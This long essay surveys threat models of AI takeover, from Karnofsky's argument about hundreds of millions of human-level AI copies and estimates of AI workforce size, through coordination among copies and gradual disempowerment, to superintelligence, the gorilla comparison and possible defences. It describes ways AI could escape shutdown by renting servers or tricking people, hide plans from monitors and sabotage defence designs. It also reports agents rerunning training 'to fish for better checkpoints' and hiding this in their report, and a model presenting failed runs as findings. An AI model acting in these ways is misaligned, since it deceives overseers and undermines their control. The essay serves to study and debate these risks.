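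Most earlier warnings about AI concerned superintelligence, meaning systems that are few but far smarter than people. Karnofsky argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He set aside why they would want to. He compared them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, to explain why having no bodies might not stop them.

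### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Developers spend far more computing power on training an AI system than on running one copy of it. Once training ends, the same computers are free to run copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and chose ones that fitted the arrival of human-level AI around 2036:

1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.
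3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 317 million years.
4. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

The copies would equal about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age (Karnofsky gives a range of 5–10%). The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. This is Kremer's loop without its slowest step, the decades it takes to raise new workers, because a software population needs only more hardware to grow.

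Either input could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a copy needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, Cotra's central estimate, the same computing power would run only about 32 million copies. Karnofsky replies that using her central estimates throughout would give more copies, because training would also take more computing power. The calculation is now mainly of historical interest, because Karnofsky imagined one system emerging from one training run in the 2030s. Companies already run large numbers of AI agents, and researchers can estimate from real chips how many more they could run.

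### How many AI workers the hardware could run

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's computers were equivalent to, based on the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's model GPT-5 produced each day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which would make it equal to only 2.4 to 24 million people.

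Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which is closer to what Karnofsky did, and got only about 100,000. Estimates for the same computers therefore vary widely depending on how we convert machine output into human work.

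A newer estimate counts agents instead of human equivalents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Li and Bye calculated how many AI chips manufacturers could make with the high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, shipped from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

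*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumes a 40-hour week, and one of its methods starts from customers' spending of about $90 billion a year. The figure is a better guide to how much AI labour customers were buying then than to how much 2027 chips could supply.

| Estimate | What it covers | Number |
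|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Computing power used to train one human-level system | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's hardware in 2025 | 7 million workers |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | The world in early 2026 | 6.8 million workers |
| Li and Bye | Chips from 2025–2027, most capable models | 33 to 171 million agents |
| Li and Bye | The same chips, cheaper model | 1.9 billion agents |

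The capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than the number of chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times.

Head counts are harder to interpret when AI systems think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as about 50 million people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects speeds of 10 to 100 times a human's, but adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the physical world may slow the copies down. Chemical reactions, for example, take the same time however fast the chemist thinks.

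The hardware for an AI population on the scale Karnofsky describes is arriving about a decade earlier than he assumed, but this does not mean that AI could fill hundreds of millions of jobs. His argument requires copies that can do more or less anything a person can do from a computer, and the agents running on this hardware still fall short of that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organization gave six recent models tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

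### Cost, servers and rivals

Recent models do better partly because they reason at length and check their work, which uses far more computing power per task. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary coding chats. If every copy in Karnofsky's calculation needed 1,000 times as much computing power, there would be 300,000 copies instead of 300 million.

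That comparison overstates the problem, because an agent that works for hours replaces more human labour than one answer in a chat. Li and Bye's estimate already counts agents and still comes to tens of millions. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in cost would be offset in under three years. But developers tend to spend such savings on longer reasoning, so the best systems may remain much less numerous than cheaper ones.

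AI systems also need servers, which people can switch off, and chips, which people make. The supply of chips is unusually concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large AI population would get around it. The systems might pay people to rent servers for them or trick them into it, much as Cortés relied on local allies, or they might appear to work for a company while using its computers for something else.

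He thinks having few AI systems might not be safe either. If people ran only a handful and left most computers free for other work, an AI that escaped could rent some of those computers and copy itself onto them.

In the neutral model of the Neanderthals' disappearance, the group with a source of replacements eventually takes over, even if it keeps losing bands. Similarly, a million deleted copies of an AI could return within hours of a shutdown if its file survived somewhere with enough computers. But the supply of chips limits how many copies can run, and for now AI systems can't make more chips without people. Closing the chip factories would stop the AI population from growing, although the existing chips would go on working for years.

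Karnofsky also lists biological weapons among the means a hidden AI population might use. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defences could improve too. He thinks cleaner air, faster detection and better immune protection could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to eight people would then die out, because each patient would infect fewer than one. People would have to build these defences before they needed them.

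Rival AI systems might also keep each other in check. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI but not to his, because it fails if the systems all have goals that differ from people's and would work together. His answer assumes the coordination that the objection questions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so no single company's systems are close to outnumbering everyone else's.

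Many copies of an AI system can still mean few decision-makers. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three models, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. Ten minds would reach agreement much more easily than ten million.

History also gives people little reason to expect that rivalry among AI systems would protect them. Spanish factions fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru, and the Incas still lost. In India, the Marathas and Hyderabad could have checked the East India Company's power but instead helped it defeat Mysore. Rivalry among AI systems would protect people only if some of the systems needed people or wanted to protect them.

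### Whether copies form a collective brain

People invent more together than they could separately because they know different things. Copies of one model share the same training, so they start with the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

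A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose many copies estimate the same quantity and we take the average. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average (a measure of its typical error) is v/n, where v is the variance for one copy and n is the number of copies. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of r, it is

variance of the average = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

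If the copies' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a million copies' estimates is no more accurate than the average of ten independent estimates. This applies to judgments that no one can check. If a computer can test the answers, as it can with many programs and proofs, only one of the million attempts has to succeed.

In Henrich's model, perfect copies of an AI system would never lose a skill or improve on one. Real copies vary somewhat, because language models generate words partly at random and each copy works on something different. Trammell expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since retraining an AI system is far easier than retraining a person.

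Experiments show that whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, which can be divided into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. According to Video Highlight's *The Research Proves*, extra agents also tended to stop helping, or to do harm, once a single agent could get more than about 45% of a task right. A capable agent leaves its teammates less to add, but they still have to wait for each other and settle disagreements.

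NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* found that teams of eight agents did best when they mixed different models. The ability of the agent that made the final decision mattered as much as the number of agents. The results fit Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' account of the collective brain, in which both diversity and organisation affect how much a group can invent.

Large teams of agents save time. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a team built on the model Kimi K2.5 that finished its work 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It is less clear whether large teams can solve harder problems. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the benefit of adding agents diminishes very quickly on hard problems. He notes that tokens per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship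 held, ten times as many tokens would bring only about 25% more experiments. But experiments also need computing power, and agents may have improved the experiments without increasing their number. The introduction to Naam's post mentions a possible counterexample. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

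Trammell explains that adding more agents might stop helping because some work has to happen in order, such as testing a change before building on it. If a tenth of a project must happen in order and agents can divide the rest perfectly, 100 agents finish it about 9 times as fast as one, and a million agents only 10 times as fast. Better tools can raise that limit. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams of agents at the time depended on elaborate instructions, and expects developers to train agents for teamwork instead. Experiments on today's teams may therefore underestimate how well later teams will work.

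### Whether copies coordinate better than people

Copies of an AI system could coordinate better than people because they have the same goals, have the same knowledge or can exchange messages quickly. They may have only some of these advantages.

Two copies can have the same character and opposite aims. If one negotiates for a buyer and the other for the seller, one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. They share a goal only if both care about the same outcome in the world, such as keeping all copies running. Copies with a goal like that would avoid the problem of the irrigation ditch, where each villager gains by staying at home while the others dig. A copy that cares only about whether the ditch gets dug has no reason to shirk. Karnofsky's threat model depends on such shared goals, and identical software doesn't guarantee them.

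Copies have their clearest advantage in sharing information. Trammell points out that a new copy can start with all the information an experienced one had in front of it, without years of education, and that copies can share code and records of their experiments. Once they start work, however, they learn different things and have to tell each other what they have learned. Thousands of agents can't all keep up with one another, just as the people of a large town can't. In the Kimi team, a coordinator gives each agent a limited job and gets back only a short summary, much as happens in human organisations.

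People can also monitor communication between AI systems. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Such screening makes it harder for agents to plan together in secret, provided that it can detect such plans.

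Copies might not need to communicate, though. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* suggests that each copy could predict what the others will do by asking what it would do itself. This could work well when they all need to make the same choice. If two copies have to meet in an unfamiliar city and can't talk, they will probably pick the same landmark.

Identical reasoning works badly when copies need to do different things. If 100 copies have to search 100 rooms and all reason identically, they will all search the same room. If each picks a room at random instead, they will search only about 63 of them. Copies also need to see the same signal to act at the same moment. By Lanchester's square law, a scattered revolt could fail even with many rebels. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to understand this and wait, as rebels often do before a civil war. Similarity also helps the defenders,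 because people who catch one copy can test it and learn how the rest are likely to behave.

### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control even if AI systems don't plan it together. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to replace people one role at a time. Each replacement may be sensible, but together they leave people with less bargaining power.

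Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of tax from people's work and 20 from companies. AI then halves people's wages and makes company profits ten times as large. At the same tax rates, the government now collects 40 from work and 200 from companies. A general strike would have threatened most of its income before, but now threatens only a sixth. The government could afford to look after everyone generously, but it has less need to because it depends less on their work for revenue.

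Kulveit and colleagues think the changes would reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could spend it on lobbying for weaker rules, and AI systems that write much of the news and entertainment could make the new arrangements seem normal. Making each system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners would still be competing.

The East India Company took over tax collection in Bengal while a Mughal emperor remained on the throne, so holding a title did not keep anyone in power. But the Company always needed Indian soldiers, taxpayers and bankers, which gave some Indians a way to bargain with it. The comparison with AI is therefore only partial, because owners of advanced AI might need almost nobody.

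People can keep political influence after they stop being economically useful, if laws and elections keep working. Retired people, most of whom no longer work, vote in large numbers in many democracies and have protected their pensions well. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and their governments still depend on human officials and police. Nobody knows whether elections would protect people as well if hardly anyone's work were needed.

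AI already does a good deal of work that people used to do. Epoch AI reports that in a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI now did tasks they had once given to a colleague or contractor. According to KSL, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work but did no part of it fully autonomously. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rapid rise is probably more informative than the exact share.

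People still make the main decisions at these companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. But supervision takes time, and the amount of work to supervise is growing quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can let AI systems do more of the checking, or it can slow down and risk falling behind a competitor that doesn't.

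## AI systems that are few but smarter than people

Karnofsky's threat model needs huge numbers of AI systems but only roughly human ability. In an older threat model, one or a few systems take control because they think far better than people do. People who worry about this usually explain it by comparing humans with other apes.

### The gorilla comparison

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that humans have weaker muscles than many animals but cleverer brains, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. He argues that our fate could likewise come to depend on a machine much more intelligent than us. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). He notes that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and asks whether humans could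 keep control of their future after creating machines more intelligent than themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. They define intelligence as the ability to predict events and steer them towards a chosen outcome. They see no reason for AI to stop at the human level, since a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron fires a few hundred times at most. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable secretly gathers money and human helpers, then releases a virus that causes cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to find a better plan than any they could invent.

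The argument's premise is the historical claim that humans control gorillas because individual humans are more intelligent. Its conclusion is that machines more intelligent than humans would control humans.

History only partly supports the claim. A forager 100,000 years ago probably had a brain much like a modern logger's, but posed little danger to gorillas as a species. The logger also has a chainsaw, a road and buyers on other continents. Intelligence was necessary, since gorillas could not have invented any of these. But most of the human advantage over gorillas came long after the difference in brains.

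Even if humans came to dominate gorillas because they were smarter, AI systems that are smarter than people might not come to dominate people. At least for now, people can design AI systems, test them, restrict them and put them to work, and gorillas can do none of this with humans. But people could lose control to AI even if intelligence doesn't explain human dominance, because an AI might win through numbers or persuasion. Evidence that human dominance came from culture therefore weakens the gorilla comparison but doesn't show that people are safe.

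### How large a lead has to be

Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Whether one AI project could get that far ahead depends on how fast AI improves and how closely its rivals follow. Bostrom describes the speed with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improvement / difficulty of improving further

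If an AI system does most of the research on itself, the research effort grows with its ability. If the difficulty of improving it stays constant, its ability then doubles at regular intervals. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader stays about 19% ahead if ability doubles every two years, and 64 times as able as the rival if it doubles every month. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to ability, ability grows by a fixed amount each month, and the leader's percentage lead gradually shrinks.

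Even a long lead may not be decisive. The United States tested a nuclear bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons for the next 49 months, until the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American design that spies had passed on. During that time, the Americans had few bombs and little wish to start another war. A hostile AI might have fewer scruples, but it too would have to turn a technical lead into control before others copied the technology.

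The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could pull so far ahead. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 and made similar objections to Bostrom's book. He thinks power comes from whole economies, where progress consists of many small innovations by different firms and each firm buys most of what it needs from others. An AI project with 0.1% of the world's productive capacity would have to double about ten times to match the rest of the world, even if no one else grew.

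Hanson has suggested that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in weeks instead of about 15 years, but he expects many owners to share the gains. The history of industrialisation gives that expectation some support, because Britain industrialised first but the United States and Germany had both overtaken it in manufacturing by 1914. This history is less reassuring for anyone outside the leading economies, because Britain had time to defeat China and rule India before its rivals caught up.

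### Whether intelligence brings power

Katja Grace (2022), in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the historical claim. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American has far more power because of what other people discovered and how well they coordinate. Grace adds that even today, geniuses live much like everyone else.

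Grace concludes that a system twice as clever as any person would mostly get a larger share of the same technology, not technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. If it took three years, that is 300,000 person-years of work, so an AI that could do the work of 1,000 people would need three centuries to repeat it alone. Grace also expects AI systems to sell their work, as most people do, instead of building a private stock of inventions, and their owners would probably keep the money.

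This is a good argument against expecting a takeover by one system slightly smarter than a person, but, as Grace accepts, it is much weaker if the system can do the work of a whole society.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools than their ancestors, not better biology. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore focus on limiting AI's power, for example by restricting what each system can access and monitoring what it does. They also doubt that AI can greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

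Limiting an AI system's access is useful advice because companies can do it without solving the harder problem of making the system trustworthy. But they also have a reason to relax the limits, because an agent that can spend money and change software is more useful than one that can't. Companies will probably give more intelligent systems more power for that reason alone.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that intelligence has little to do with dominance. He pointed out that the smartest people don't usually run things, and that politicians often have cleverer staff who don't want their jobs. He thinks species with social hierarchies, such as chimpanzees and wolves, evolved a drive to dominate, and that orangutans are clever but lack this drive because they aren't social. He expects engineers to build AI systems that are clever but loyal, like the politicians' staff.

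LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to rule, but an AI could harm people without that desire. Palm-oil planters have cleared much of the orangutans' forest without wanting to rule orangutans. An AI with almost any ambitious goal could find money, computers and freedom from interference useful. Staff can also be disloyal, as when Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengal ruler's army, kept his troops out of the battle of Plassey. LeCun's reassurance depends on engineers giving AI systems the right motives, which they can't yet do reliably. The comparison between clever and less clever people also covers only a narrow range of ability, so it is weak evidence about a much larger gap.

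### What AI inherits from people

If human dominance came from accumulated knowledge, AI may already have much of what it needs. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, most of them text. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read that much. Franklin's sailors died in the Arctic without the knowledge that let Inuit families live there, but a language model starts with whatever people have written about Inuit hunting, as well as surgery, tax law and the history of coups.

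Grace makes this point against her own argument. Her best guess is that AI systems will get more out of humanity's stock of information than people do and will coordinate better, which could make them even better placed to compete with people than the argument from individual intelligence suggests. On this view, the collective brain makes AI more worrying, because humans built up their knowledge through slow, error-prone copying, and a machine can take in much of that knowledge within months.

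An AI that knows everything in print has caught up with humanity as a whole but hasn't overtaken it, because people have access to the same material. They can also use AI tools to search it. Grace argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have such tools, which could leave a much smaller gap between the two.

A single system still has the advantage that it can combine knowledge that people divide among specialists. A thousand fields of expertise form 499,500 possible pairs, and very few people master both fields in even one pair. In Creanza and colleagues' simulations of invention, contact between separate traditions produced bursts of new combinations. A system that knows both kidney medicine and pump design could make such connections without waiting for two specialists to meet.

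Inherited knowledge also includes a lot about people. Just as Pizarro could learn from Cortés how to capture an emperor, an AI system can read about known swindles and coups, and about the plans people publish for controlling AI. Unlike the Incas, people today can run thousands of tests on copies of an AI system before deploying it.

### What the written record leaves out

Some knowledge exists only in people's skills and habits. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found no one who had succeeded using written instructions alone. Those who succeeded had contact with people who had already built one, and some laboratories failed even with such contact. The builders often didn't know which details mattered, so they couldn't have written them all down. Grace adds that a factory contains its designers'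 work in a form that even its owner may not understand.

Written instructions may not be enough even in software, which requires no manual skill. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Two models that had never seen the paper each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. One achieved at most 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for speed, apparently by copying earlier methods, and the other achieved none. Newer models that had probably read the paper during training, and a model that was given the text in another test, also fell short of the original result, so knowing the idea did not enable them to carry it out. The experiment covers only one invention, but it directly tests how much an AI gains from having read the solution.

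Experience can teach what texts leave out, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a test based on a complex board game suggests current AI systems struggle to learn from it. Cortés, by contrast, had years of practice in the Caribbean before he reached Mexico.

New science also needs experiments. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the objection that science may be impossible "without access to extensive physical resources". A better mind can learn more from each experiment, but only up to a point. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals causes a reaction, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average. A cleverer researcher mixes half of them together, sees whether the reaction occurs, and keeps halving the group that must contain the chemical responsible. This takes 10 weeks. But if each test gives only a yes or a no, even a perfect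 mind can't guarantee an answer in fewer than 10 tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results.

Intelligence can therefore save years of laboratory work without eliminating it. Computer simulations can replace some tests where people understand the physics well enough. Yudkowsky has also pointed out that companies make DNA and proteins to order, so a system without hands could begin laboratory work by email. That weakens the objection, but it also gives defenders a chance to detect misuse, since the companies can check who is ordering and what the sequence does.

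Manufacturing is slower still. A design for a drone or a filter is useless until someone finds the materials and makes it, and a large factory can take years to build. An AI could shorten this by persuading or paying the owners of existing factories. It would then depend on people whose help it could lose, at least until robots could do the same work.

### Discoveries and ordinary work

AI can do mathematics without factories or laboratories. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours for all six problems.

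The problems were new, so AlphaProof can't have copied the answers, but the people who set them already knew the solutions. AI has since improved greatly and can now add to published research. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied an AI system to the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. The system sped up a calculation more than tenfold without losing accuracy for 496 articles, and developed a new extension for 923. This is evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people already know, although each extension started from questions, data and code that people had supplied.

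AI has also beaten people at research where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

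AI does worse on less clearly defined work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the newest models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. In an earlier round of the same tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that called for judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

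A larger study found that AI agents were also short of new ideas. For twelve weeks, 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026). In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. The agents' research was rigorous, but *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that it was less novel than people's and that the agents still needed human guidance.

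AI may be strongest where it can try many ideas and quickly find out which ones work, which would help explain both its successes and its failures. The proof checker Lean can automatically reject a bad proof, but no program can reliably identify which research questions are worth asking. Taking over a country is much more like choosing good research questions than proving theorems. A plan can't be checked against a known answer, feedback may take months, and a failed attempt can alert the people who would stop the next one.

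This weakness may not last, though. In October the best models already met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. Epoch AI also removes tasks that AI can already do, including a simple charting task, so the remaining tasks understate how useful the models are. AI can still complete only a small share of freelance projects in fields such as design and architecture to a client's standard, but that share has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

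### What defenders could copy

The Mapuche caught up with Spanish cavalry within a few decades because they could breed horses themselves. Whether people could catch up with a hostile AI similarly depends on which of its advantages they can also acquire.

| AI's advantage | Could defenders acquire it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | They already have it | Finding and using it as quickly |
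| Better planning and design | Yes, from another AI system of similar ability | It may be too far behind or share the attacker's aims |
| Computers and factories | Yes, but slowly | Shortages of chips, power and builders |
| Secrecy about its plans | No, but tests and monitoring could reduce it | The system may behave well when watched |
| Access and public trust | No, but people could withdraw them | They may depend on the system's work |

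Vitalik Buterin's case for defence relies mainly on other AI systems. He was responding to AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a company's AI deceives its makers, wins the government's trust and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but doubted its ending. He reasoned that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install air filters and disease sensors in buildings. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own computers and is loyal to them. He generally advises protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") instead of using universal surveillance to catch every attacker, because an AI could seize the surveillance system and use it to attack.

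Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a real conflict might be messier than the one in his scenario, that hostility to open-source AI can be risky, and that a single dominant AI is a bad goal. He also accepts that a friendly rival AI could block any particular attack if it prepared in time. But he doubts that such a rival would exist, because the leading companies might have merged by then or be using equally untrustworthy systems. Protective measures also can't stop some threats. For example, people deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all day.

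The AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagree most about how much a delay matters. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose, and thinks that making an AI trustworthy could by itself put a company more than three months behind. Davidson replies that six months matters less if the attacker needs years to build physical equipment. For example, if an attack takes 24 months to prepare and the defences take 15, defenders who start six months late finish in month 21, three months before the attack is ready. If the attack takes only 12 months, they finish nine months too late. Davidson's reply is convincing for an AI that needs its own factories, but not for one that can use existing laboratories or persuade officials to hand over control.

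The researcher Abram Demski raises a different problem. AI would design the defences, so if all the best systems were working together against people, they could quietly produce poor designs for any defence that threatened their plans. Davidson suggests asking human experts and the AI for separate lists of the 50 most promising defences. It would be suspicious if the AI left out a good idea. Kokotajlo doubts that a company would act on such evidence, because an AI that is hiding something can look much like one that merely has different priorities.

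Owen and Bye's experiment gives some support to both. The agents repeated nearly identical training runs until luck made their methods look better, and one described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing. The researchers caught the deception, but only by going through each result and the agents' reasoning. A more capable system might leave no such notes, and few organisations check every piece of work that closely.

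Yudkowsky thinks people probably won't build defences early even when they could. He asks why nobody prepared an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before those delusions appeared. One such failure doesn't show that people will always fail to prepare, but someone would have to pay for Buterin's filters and sensors years before an attack that may never come.

Having several hostile AI systems might not help either. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, expects they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. A third commenter suggests that one of them might get a larger share by siding with people against the others. Thane Ruthenis replies that people couldn't enforce the bargain once the AI no longer needed them. Tlaxcala had the same problem with the Spaniards once the Mexica had fallen.
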